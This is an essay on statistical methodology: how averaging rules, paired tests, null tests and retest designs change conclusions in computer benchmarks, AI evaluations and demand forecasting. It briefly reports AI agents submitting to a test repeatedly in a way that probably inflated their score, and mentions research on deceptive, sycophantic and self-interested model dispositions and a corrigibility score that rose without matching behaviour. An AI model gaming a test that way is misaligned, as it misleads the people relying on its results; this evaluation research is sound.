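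The standard argument for geometric means comes from Fleming and Wallace's 1986 article on computer speed, *How not to lie with statistics*. People often compared computers by dividing their running times by a reference machine's and averaging the ratios. With a geometric mean, the choice of reference machine cannot affect the ranking. If G is the geometric mean, then G(x/b) = G(x)/G(b), so two computers with running times x and y score G(x)/G(b) and G(y)/G(b) relative to a reference machine with times b. Changing the reference multiplies both scores by the same factor.

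Arithmetic means don't have this property. Fleming and Wallace's article included running times for three processors on two programs, with program 1 making up 60% of the workload and program 2 making up 40%. The first two and last two rows below are from Smith (1988), *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*. The middle rows are calculated from the same times. Lower is better in every row.

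| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on program 1 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Time on program 2 | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, X as baseline | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, Y as baseline | 1.40 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| Arithmetic mean of ratios, Z as baseline | 1.10 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean of times | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |
| Arithmetic mean of times | 28 | 38 | 32 |

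When ratios are averaged with the arithmetic mean, each processor ranks fastest when it is the baseline. The geometric mean ranks processor Y first with any baseline.

But Y takes the longest to do the work, which was the point of Smith's reply. He accepted that the geometric mean is consistent, but called it "consistently wrong", because the ultimate measure of a computer is the time it needs for a given amount of work. Fleming and Wallace also recommended arithmetic means where the sum of the times matters, and used these figures to illustrate it. Smith proposed averaging the times before dividing by the baseline, which gives Y a score of 38/28 = 1.36 relative to X. This ranking doesn't depend on the baseline either, so consistency alone can't settle which average to use.

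A textbook supplement, *Choosing the Right Mean*, gives a starker example, in which two computers tie on the geometric mean although one is 9.1 times faster in total time. They would be equally fast only for someone who ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

### When is each average right?

The same conflict arises with forecasts. Suppose a correction raises the error on a popular product from 1,000 units to 1,100 and lowers the error on a minor one from 4 to 2. The total error rises by 10%, from 1,004 units to 1,102. But the ratios of new to old error are 1.1 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is √(1.1 × 0.5) = 0.74, which suggests a 26% improvement. Their arithmetic mean, 0.80, also suggests an improvement.

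The change in the total is actually a weighted average of the same ratios:

total after / total before = Σ wᵢrᵢ

Here wᵢ is the product's share of the total baseline error. In this example the popular product has a weight of 0.996. When the baseline errors are equal, so are the weights, and the plain arithmetic mean is correct. If the baseline had missed by 10 units on both products in the earlier example, ratios of 1/2 and 2 would mean new errors of 5 and 20. The total error would have risen from 20 to 25, a ratio of 1.25, which is the mean of 1/2 and 2.

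A warehouse that pays for every misjudged unit should compare total errors, in money if the cost per unit differs between products. A geometric mean of the error ratios suits someone who wants to know whether a method generally reduces errors, perhaps to use it on other products of unknown size. An unweighted arithmetic mean of the ratios is harder to justify unless the baseline errors on all products cost about the same.

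Very small numerators can also distort the geometric mean. If errors rise by 10% on nine products and fall from 1 unit to 0.001 on a tenth, the geometric mean is 0.55. Davydenko and Fildes recommend discarding the largest 5% and the smallest 5% of the values nᵢ ln rᵢ, but they round the number of values to discard down, so with ten products they would discard none. Reporting the ratio of the totals alongside AvgRelMAE is probably best, because a reader who sees 1.10 and 0.74 can tell that errors changed differently for large and small products.

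### Performance gap recovered

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a popular ratio in AI safety research. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study how people might supervise models more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new data, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained a separate copy of the larger model on correct labels and used its performance as the ceiling.

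PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling score − weak score)

If the small model scores 60%, the larger model trained on its labels scores 70%, and the ceiling is 80%, PGR is 0.5. Burns and colleagues typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks. They usually recovered only about 10% when the task was predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

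Researchers still use the formula unchanged, for example in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025). PGR can be below 0 or above 1. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) tested image classifiers on 19 kinds of corrupted images. PGR was negative for 11 of them because the larger model did worse than the small one that supervised it.

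The denominator of PGR is a difference between two measured scores, so it can be close to zero by chance. These are invented results for three tasks, in percent:

| Task | Weak | Weak-to-strong | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 60 | 65 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 70 | 72 | 71 | 2.00 |

The mean PGR is 0.92, which suggests that the method recovers nearly the whole gap. If a slightly different test had put the third task's ceiling at 69.5 instead of 71, that task's PGR would be −4 and the mean would be −1.08. A geometric mean would not solve this, because PGR can be zero or negative. Burns and colleagues took the median across their 22 language tasks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes the same instability and the remedy Smith had recommended for computers, to average the scores first and then calculate one ratio. In this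 example, that gives 0.41 with the ceiling at 71 and 0.43 with it at 69.5.

Averaging first can hide opposite errors, though. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) examines attempts to correct models that saw test questions during training, so that their inflated performance returns to that of a clean model. If a correction leaves scores above the clean model's on half of the questions and below them by the same amount on the other half, the gap between the average scores is zero, even though no question matches the clean model. The paper recommends taking the absolute gap on each question before averaging. That makes sense if the aim is to restore each answer, but if the aim is a higher overall score, gains and losses should be allowed to cancel.

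PGR also doesn't show the size of the gain. Recovering 97% of a 2-point gap adds 1.9 points, while recovering 23% of a 20-point gap adds 4.6. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported a PGR of 0.97 for methods that AI agents developed, against 0.23 for the best of four existing methods that two researchers had spent a week tuning. Both figures are for the same models and data, so they can be compared fairly, although the agents could submit answers to the test as often as they liked, which probably inflated their score. The models were chosen partly because the gap between them was substantial. When the team tried another of the agents' ideas, with a PGR of 0.78, on a production model, the score rose by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

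A related score divides the gain by the distance to a perfect score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents train models to be less deceptive, less sycophantic and so on, with several benchmarks for each problem. On each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the gap that the training closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

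One way to average results across benchmarks is to take the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. A method with no gain on one benchmark then scores zero overall. One minus the closed fraction is the relative error, (1 − score)/(1 − baseline), but averaging relative errors with a geometric mean can rank methods differently. Suppose one method closes half of the gap on each of two benchmarks, and another closes 90% on one and 10% on the other. Under either measure, the geometric mean is 0.5 for the first method and 0.3 for the second. The first method therefore wins on closed fractions, where higher is better, and the second wins on relative errors, where lower is better.

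| | Closed fractions | Geometric mean (higher is better) | Relative errors | Geometric mean (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even method | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uneven method | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.3 |

The even method wins if we average closed fractions, but the uneven one wins if we average relative errors, so a description of a scoring rule needs to say which quantity was averaged as well as that the mean was geometric. Closed fractions were the sensible choice for Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who wanted methods that improved every benchmark.

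### Ranking coding agents

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, studied benchmarks on which AI agents try to make existing software run faster. One of them, SWE-fficiency, has 498 tasks. On each task, it divides the agent's speedup by that of an expert's reference solution to get a speedup ratio, SR, and it combines these with a harmonic mean:

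score = N / Σ (1/SRᵢ)

Since 1/SR is the running time with the agent's solution divided by the running time with the reference, this score is one divided by the arithmetic mean of running-time ratios. It therefore has the same asymmetry as MASE. Matching the reference adds 1 to the sum, and running ten times as fast adds 0.1, but the worst possible result adds 1,000, because any SR below 0.001 counts as 0.001. A failed solution counts as no change, so if the reference makes a program 700 times faster, a failed attempt adds about 700. Depending on the agent, the ten worst tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum.

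Chen and colleagues rescored the results of eight agents, each built on a different model. In one version they raised the minimum SR from 0.001 to 0.5, so no task could add more than 2 to the sum. They also counted the tasks on which each agent beat the reference.

| Model | Official score | Score with a minimum SR of 0.5 | Tasks faster than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 212 |
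| GPT-5 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 228 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 259 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.106 | 0.818 | 185 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.102 | 0.888 | 235 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.031 | 0.613 | 38 |

All three columns use the same solutions from the eight agents, which form 28 pairs. Ranking the agents by the last column instead of the official score reverses the order of 11 pairs and drops Claude Opus 4.5 from first place to fifth. Changing only the minimum SR reverses 8 pairs.

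Another benchmark, GSO, officially scores agents by the number of tasks on which they at least match the reference. It ranks the same eight agents but orders 9 pairs of them differently than SWE-fficiency does. That number falls to 6 if both benchmarks use GSO's rule and rises to 11 if both use the harmonic mean, so part of the disagreement comes from the scoring rule and part from the tasks.

Smith recommended averaging computer speeds with the harmonic mean, because it tracks total running time. But SWE-fficiency divides by the reference before averaging, which he advised against, so its score tracks total running time only if every program would take equally long with the reference solution. Counting the tasks that beat the reference doesn't measure total time either, since a solution 1% slower than the reference counts the same as a complete failure. Chen and colleagues consider it reasonable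 to penalise severe slowdowns, and suggest choosing a rule to suit the use and publishing each task's share of the score. For most users, a penalty of up to 999 seems excessive, because one failed task can outweigh hundreds of successful ones.

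## Why score the same inputs before and after?

Even under a sensible scoring rule, a higher score can be luck. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 test questions correctly before an intervention and 128 after it. A researcher can't tell from the two totals alone whether to expect a similar gain of 4 percentage points on other questions of the same kind. That also depends on how many individual answers changed, which the researcher can find only by comparing the model's answers to the same questions before and after.

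### The variance of a difference

Let B be the baseline's score on a question and A the score after the intervention, each 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Write a and b for the distances of A and B from their averages over all questions. Then A − B lies a − b from its own average, and

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging each term over the questions gives the variances and the covariance:

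Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The standard error of the average difference is the square root of Var(A − B)/n, where n is the number of questions. It measures how much the average difference typically differs from its true value by chance.

If the two scores come from separate sets of questions, their covariance is zero. With the same questions it is usually positive, because questions that were hard for the model before the intervention mostly stay hard afterwards. A test with unusually many hard questions lowers both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that effect.

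Without pairing, the standard errors in the example are 3.47 points before and 3.40 after, so the difference has a standard error of √(3.47² + 3.40²) = 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −5.5 to +13.5 points. For a paired comparison, the researcher also needs the gains (questions that go from wrong to right) and the losses (from right to wrong). Here are two possibilities:

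| | 10 gains, 2 losses | 40 gains, 32 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 118 | 88 |
| Wrong both times | 70 | 40 |
| Covariance | 0.206 | 0.056 |
| Paired standard error | 1.7 points | 4.2 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | +0.6 to +7.4 | −4.3 to +12.3 |
| Exact McNemar p | 0.04 | 0.41 |

The score rises from 120 to 128 in both columns. That rise is reasonable evidence of a real improvement when it comes from 10 gains and 2 losses, but it is indistinguishable from noise when it comes from 40 gains and 32 losses. Pairing barely helps in the second case because so many answers changed.

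On each question, A − B is 1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise, so its variance is g + l − (g − l)², where g and l are the shares of questions that are gains and losses. The last term is usually tiny, so the standard error of the average difference is about √(gains + losses)/n, where gains and losses are counts and n is the number of questions. Detecting an improvement of a given size therefore takes more questions when more answers change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point improvement at the 5% significance level, a test needs about 290 questions if 6% of answers change and about 1,760 if 36% do.

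Statisticians have known for decades that comparing scores on the same inputs gives a more precise estimate of a difference. Language-model evaluators now use this method mainly because of Miller (2024), who recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* analysing the score difference on each question whenever two models are evaluated on the same test. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) describe adopting it for a public collection of more than 70 evaluations in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), leading models' scores on the same questions have correlations of 0.3 to 0.7, so pairing is a "free" gain in precision.

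Miller's estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions is too high, which matters because people may use it to plan tests. The estimate is for two models whose question scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5. It assumes that the difference between the models' scores on a question has a variance of 1/9, but the formula gives 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12, so about 730 questions are enough.

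The gain from pairing can be modest when the models were trained separately. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small open models on 1,497 questions. Pairing reduced the standard error from about 1.6 points to 1.3, and 5 of the 15 comparisons between models were significant with or without pairing. A model and its steered or edited copy usually have much more in common, so pairing should help more.

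### Which test fits which scores?

McNemar's test is for answers scored only as right or wrong. It ignores the answers that stayed the same and treats each of the others as a coin toss, because a useless intervention should cause gains and losses equally often. The chance of at least 10 heads in 12 tosses is 79/4,096, or 0.019. Doubling it, to allow for equally lopsided results in the other direction, gives the p-value of 0.04. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that does this exact calculation for fewer than 25 changed answers. For 25 or more, it uses the approximation χ² = (|gains − losses| − 1)² / (gains + losses).

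With only 12 changed answers, the usual normal approximation would have given p = 0.02 and overstated the evidence. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against such approximations for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is for scores that can change by different amounts, such as ratings. The researcher drops the inputs whose scores didn't change, ranks the remaining changes by size, and compares the total rank of the improvements with that of the deteriorations. Suppose six ratings on a 100-point scale change by +1, +2, +3, +4, +5 and −60. The improvements' ranks total 15 and the deterioration's rank is 6. The ranks favour the intervention (though not significantly, with six inputs), while the mean change is −7.5. Because the test uses ranks, it suits ratings whose exact spacing means little, but not errors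 that cost money in proportion to their size. If every score is right or wrong, all the changes are the same size and the test adds nothing to McNemar's.

The paired bootstrap can give a confidence interval for almost any summary, including medians and ratios like AvgRelMAE. A program draws n questions at random from the test, so that some can appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps each question's before and after scores together. It recalculates the summary and repeats the draw thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for a plain mean over many questions, where the formula is enough. The bootstrap also doesn't make up for having very few questions, because it can only reuse the ones in the test.

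These methods, in their basic form, assume that the questions are independent. Many tests break this assumption by asking several questions about one passage, or the same question in several languages. Suppose the 200 questions cover 20 passages with ten questions each, and all ten gains come from one passage and both losses from another. Perhaps the intervention only helped the model with one text. A clustered standard error accounts for this by adding up the deviations within each passage before squaring them:

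SE = (1/n) × √( Σ over passages (Σ (dᵢ − d̄))² )

Here dᵢ is the change on question i and d̄ is the average change, 0.04. The standard error is 5.0 points instead of 1.7, so the average change of 4 points is no longer evidence of an improvement. A bootstrap can account for the same clustering by drawing whole passages instead of individual questions. Miller found that the clustered standard error of a single model's score was 3.05 times the naive one on the reading benchmark DROP, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading benchmark.

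Researchers also often try several versions of an intervention, which makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair with a paired test. At least one of the six tests gave a false alarm 19% of the time. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests reduced this to 4%. Someone who tries ten steering strengths and reports the best one needs a similar correction.

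### Noise from the questions and noise from the answers

A model that samples its words may get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated this noise from the noise that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. If the model answers each question K times and the researcher averages the scores, the two parts add up like this:

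variance = variance between questions + (average variance within a question)/K

The measured difference between two models varies from question to question, and it also varies when the models answer the same question again. Scoring both models on the same questions, called pairing, mainly reduces the first kind of variation, and averaging over extra answers reduces only the second, so the two work well together. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half of them has to beat another by about 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test. Wang estimates that either pairing or averaging alone lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and that doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

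Wang used 500 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's score over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

In Wang's data, which cover more than 100,000 pairs of models, the noise from sampling answers was typically larger than the noise from the questions. When models answered each question once, the paired standard error was usually close to √(p(1−p)/n), where p is a model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. For 200 questions and an accuracy of 60%, that is 3.5 points, which is the standard error when about 48 answers change between right and wrong. An intervention that changes only 12 answers therefore has a much smaller effect on them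 than swapping one model for another usually does.

Some researchers rerun a test several times and report the spread of the total scores as their error bar. This leaves out the noise from the choice of questions, so the error bar is fine for a conclusion about these particular questions but too small for one about all questions like them.

Miller advises against trying to reduce variance by setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance among answers to the same question is 1/6. At temperature zero, every chance becomes either 0 or 1, so the variance between questions rises to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either setting, but at temperature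 zero extra answers can't reduce it.

Collecting enough extra answers can make even a trivial difference statistically significant, but significance doesn't show whether the difference is worth having. Wang points out that if one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has 61%, a researcher can eventually be sure that the second is better.

### Testing the unchanged model against itself

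A null test checks the whole procedure. The researcher runs the baseline twice and analyses the second run as if it came after an intervention. The true difference is zero, so a 95% interval should exclude zero only about one time in 20.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a null test that compared two runs of the same version, across 40 versions and settings of two small open models. On questions measuring self-interest, meaning whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, the two runs typically differed by about 3 points. The interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected by chance. Without the null test, a reader could easily mistake a 3-point change for an effect of training.

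A null test only measures noise from sources that vary between its two runs. Kaplan also found that the unmodified model's results differed by up to about 3 points between servers, a difference that two runs on one server would not show. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, reran the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders to see how many answers changed without compression. The scoring program has to stay the same too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, raised a model's accuracy on grade-school math from 23% to 57% by changing only how the program extracted the final answer from the text.

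### Retesting only the failures

Developers often collect the questions a model got wrong, apply a fix, and run those questions again. This can make even an unchanged model seem to improve. Imagine a test with 100 easy questions, each of which the model gets right 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, each of which it gets right 30% of the time. On average it gets 120 right and 80 wrong. These are the expected results of a second run:

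| First run | Questions | Right on the second run | Wrong on the second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 90 | 30 |
| Wrong | 80 | 30 | 50 |

The number of correct answers stays at 120, with 30 gains and 30 losses. But a developer who retests only the 80 failures will see 30 pass, and may report that the fix solved 38% of them. Some of the failures were due to bad luck, which tends not to repeat, so the retest shows regression to the mean.

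Retesting every question, instead of only the ones the model failed, solves the problem because it also shows which answers went from right to wrong. If retesting them all is impractical, the developer can use one baseline run to find the questions the model fails, then compare the intervention with a fresh baseline run on those questions.

An effect picked because it was the largest of several is also likely to shrink when measured again. In a preliminary run, Kaplan measured seven traits of a model after harmful training and found that its score on self-interest dropped by about 18 points, one of the clearest shifts. On newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. The preliminary estimate was very uncertain, so the two figures are compatible, but Kaplan notes that some shrinkage is expected when a trait is chosen this way.

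### When the total hardly moves

Gains and losses can also cancel out. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, studied compression, which makes models cheaper to run, mostly by storing their numbers with fewer bits. They counted flips, meaning answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These are some of their results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

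| Model and compression method | Change in accuracy (points) | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, 4-bit AWQ | −0.15 | 6.36% |
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit SmoothQuant | −0.24 | 3.73% |
| Yi 6B, 8-bit bitsandbytes | 0.00 | 3.62% |
| Llama 2 70B, 8-bit GPTQ | −0.01 | 0.26% |

Compression turns nearly as many wrong answers right as right answers wrong, even though a wrong answer has three other options to move to and only one of them is right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's lower confidence when it is wrong. In the uncompressed Llama 2 13B, the gap in probability between the top two options was 0.72 when the model was right and 0.44 when it was wrong, so a small disturbance changes wrong answers more easily. With 4-bit AWQ, 6.0% of the right answers changed, compared with 14.6% of the wrong ones. Their figures imply that a little under half of the changed wrong answers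 became right, more than the third expected by chance.

Retesting only the questions a model got wrong is misleading even if the model answers the same way every time. The compressed Llama 2 13B correctly answered about 7% of the questions the original got wrong, so a developer who looked only at those questions could claim that compression fixed the model.

It is less clear how much flips matter to users. Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to 80 two-part conversations out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 after, depending on the method. But the version that scored 7.23 had flipped on only 0.26% of the MMLU questions, and one compressed version of Llama 2 13B scored 6.86, higher than the original's 6.52. Dutta and colleagues attribute such improvements to noise in GPT-4's grading, which could equally explain some of the declines.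 They describe flips as a warning of changed behaviour that may or may not cause visible harm, which seems about right.

Compression is supposed to leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so every changed answer counts against it. Most other interventions are supposed to change something, so evaluations should report their gains and losses separately. Steering, for example, shifts behaviour the wrong way on some inputs, and some human corrections make a forecast worse.

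Singh found the same cancellation on a larger scale, among 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of them, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

A claim that nothing changed needs its own test, because a small study can miss almost any difference. The researcher first chooses a margin, such as ±2 points, and then checks whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. With 40 gains and 32 losses on 200 questions, the 90% interval runs from −3 to +11 points, which shows neither an improvement nor equivalence. Kaplan reports the smallest margin that would contain the interval, here ±11 points.

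Equivalence can take a lot of questions to establish. Singh compared two 4-bit versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems. Their accuracy differed by 0.58 points, but they disagreed on which problems they got right in 17.7% of cases. By Singh's formula, showing that they are within 2 points of each other would take 2,730 problems:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 0.1766 / 0.02²

This is meant to give an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero, but 80% is the chance that each of the two one-sided tests succeeds. Both succeed only about 60% of the time, so an 80% chance of success would require about 3,800 problems. This error doesn't affect Singh's main complaint. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, none came with a margin declared in advance.

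### Mean, median or count?

The figure of about 30% from Peyrard and colleagues, for how often the choice between mean, median and count changes the winner, combines quite different rates:

| Methods compared | Pairs of systems in a different order | Evaluations with a different winner | Evaluations with a different top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and median | 4% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean and count | 9% | 40% | 49% |
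| Median and count | 9% | 41% | 55% |

As test sets grew, the disagreement between counting and the other two methods shrank and then levelled off, so noise isn't its only cause. Some disagreement would remain with any amount of data, because counting measures only how often a system does better, while the mean also reflects by how much.

The choice of significance test mattered less, as long as the test was paired. Peyrard and colleagues found significant differences for 41% of pairs with a paired t-test (which compares means), 40% with the Wilcoxon test, and 35% with the sign test, which applies McNemar's coin-toss calculation to any kind of score. With an unpaired test of medians, they found significant differences for only 21%.

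### What pairing cannot repair

Pairing makes a measurement more precise, but it doesn't ensure that the metric measures the right thing or that the test questions are representative. In the corrigibility test by Pres and colleagues, the score rose without a matching change in behaviour. Pairing would only have narrowed the interval around that misleading rise.

Kaplan argues that if an AI judge makes the same mistakes before and after a change, those mistakes cancel out in the comparison, unless the change falls within the judge's blind spots. This exception could be common. If a judge overrates long answers and an intervention makes answers longer, the bias will look like an improvement on every input.

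Kaplan's main result shows that a paired comparison can be precise and still mislead. Kaplan compared a model trained on medical advice that was 75% harmful with a copy trained only on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, the harmful training lowered the share of acceptable answers on self-interest by 1.2 points, well within the noise. Without reasoning, the models differed by 30 points. Kaplan had paired the comparison and resampled whole groups of related questions, and the null test had worked, but anyone who tested the models only with reasoning on would have concluded that the training did almost nothing.

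## Do human corrections improve a model's output?

Demand forecasting offers some of the best evidence on this question, because companies often keep the software's forecast, the manager's corrected version, and the actual demand, which shows which forecast was closer. Davydenko and Fildes studied these records at a European maker of household and personal care products. Between March 2004 and July 2007, its software produced 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 products. The company's experts changed 4,779 (69%) to account for factors the software left out. They raised 3,394 forecasts, typically by about half, and lowered 1,385, typically by about a quarter.

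| Measure | All corrections | Upward | Downward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE (mean percentage error) | 47.9% → 56.9% | 38.9% → 61.5% | 70.5% → 45.1% |
| MdAPE (median percentage error) | 25.0% → 20.0% | 25.5% → 20.7% | 23.9% → 17.3% |
| AvgRelMAE (below 1 is better) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Share of corrections that helped | 57.1% | 53.5% | 66.1% |

The experts' corrections increased MAPE, so a manager who looked only at that measure would tell the experts to stop. But the corrections also reduced MdAPE by a fifth, and AvgRelMAE shows a 10% improvement. The measures give conflicting results only for upward corrections, since downward corrections improved every measure that Davydenko and Fildes calculated.

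### Why raising a forecast looks so harmful

Suppose the software predicts 100 units of a product for each of five months, and an expert raises every forecast to 130.

| Demand | Error before | Error after | Percentage error before | Percentage error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 40 | 10 | 29% | 7% |
| 135 | 35 | 5 | 26% | 4% |
| 130 | 30 | 0 | 23% | 0% |
| 125 | 25 | 5 | 20% | 4% |
| 30 | 70 | 100 | 233% | 333% |

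The corrections help in four months out of five and cut the total error from 200 units to 120. MdAPE falls from 26% to 4%, but MAPE rises from 66% to 70%. In the first month, the expert removes 30 units of error, which lowers the percentage error by 21 points. In the last month, the expert adds 30 units, which raises it by 100 points, because the error is divided by a demand of 30 instead of 140.

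MAPE's bias against upward corrections is systematic, because raising a forecast does the most harm when demand turns out to be low, while lowering one does the most when demand turns out to be high.

Davydenko and Fildes checked for this pattern within each product. The improvement in units had an average rank correlation with demand of 0.47 for upward corrections and −0.44 for downward ones. (Their formula has the subtraction the other way round, but the text makes the intended meaning clear.) Even with the most extreme 2% of percentage errors discarded, the MAPE for upward corrections still rose from 31.0% to 40.6%.

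### Does AvgRelMAE settle the matter?

Whether corrections appear to improve forecasts can depend on the type of average used. *Measuring the Accuracy of Judgmental Adjustments to SKU-level Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010), an earlier version of the study, divided each product's error after correction by its error before. The geometric mean of these ratios was 0.90, a 10% improvement, but the arithmetic mean was 1.02, a 2% deterioration. For upward corrections alone, the geometric mean was 0.96 and the arithmetic mean was 1.12. The arithmetic mean was high partly because of a few very large ratios from products with short histories.

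The geometric mean is better here for judging how corrections affect forecasts for a typical product. But using AvgRelMAE means assuming that an error of 20 units is exactly twice as bad as an error of 10, that forecasting one unit too many is as bad as forecasting one too few, and that halving the error on a minor product matters as much as halving it on a popular one with an equally long record. Davydenko and Fildes state the first assumption and say that the choice of measure depends on the purpose.

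The second assumption can determine whether the corrections count as an improvement. In the five-month example, the original forecasts fall short of demand by 130 units in total and exceed it by 70. The raised forecasts fall short by only 15 but exceed it by 105. If a leftover unit costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a missed sale, as it might for fresh food, the corrections lose money. For a product that keeps for years, they would almost certainly save money.

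None of the study's measures totals the errors in money, so the study can't show whether the corrections were worth the cost of the experts' time. The downward corrections very probably made the forecasts better. The upward corrections look like a small improvement for a company whose costs roughly fit the assumptions of AvgRelMAE, though a 53.5% success rate is unimpressive given that the experts chose which forecasts to change.

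### What other companies' forecasts show

The manufacturer was one of four companies in an earlier project. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, compared forecasts before and after correction at three manufacturers and a retailer:

| Corrections | MAPE | MdAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% |
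| Retailer, upward | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% |

The manufacturers' upward corrections show the same reversal, but the retailer's do not, because both measures roughly doubled. Although percentage errors are still biased against upward corrections, the retailer's staff also misjudged demand. In half the cases where they raised a forecast, demand was no higher than the software's figure, so any increase was a mistake.

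The manufacturers' staff made that mistake in 34% of their upward corrections, which added 44 points to the percentage error on average. In another 32%, they were right to raise the forecast but raised it too far. The median forecast in this group was about 10% too low before correction and about 9% too high afterwards. Raising these forecasts by about half as much would have removed most of the bias.

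*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) concluded that corrections improved forecast accuracy on average in three of the four companies it studied. Large corrections tended to help more than small ones, which often reduced accuracy. A plausible reason is that people make large corrections only when they know something definite, such as the date of a promotion.

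Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, reached a harsher verdict. They studied forecasts for pharmaceutical products that experts in 35 countries had adjusted, and found the experts "equally good at best" and more often worse than the model. Davydenko and Fildes object that this study used the root mean square percentage error, which squares the percentages before averaging them and so gives even more weight to months with low demand. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the experts helped. Franses and Legerstee also found that the experts put too much weight on their own contribution, which matches the overshooting at the manufacturers. In *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (2011), they report that accuracy improves when the correction gets less weight:

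final forecast = software forecast + w × (expert forecast − software forecast)

With w = 0.5, a correction from 100 to 130 becomes a correction from 100 to 115. The evidence that experts overreact, particularly when correcting upwards, is fairly consistent. Whether their corrections improve the model's output depends on the company and the measure.

### Compared with the person or with the model?

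So far the baseline has been the software's forecast, which may itself be poor. The retailer's downward corrections cut MAPE from 40.9% to 28.5%, but simply assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's gave 24.5%. The company would therefore have done better to replace the software's forecast than to have staff correct it.

*Properties of expert adjustments of model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2009) reports that expert corrections are largely predictable, and that they depend much more on the expert's own previous correction than on the model's past errors. A company could therefore automate the predictable part and then check what the expert still contributes.

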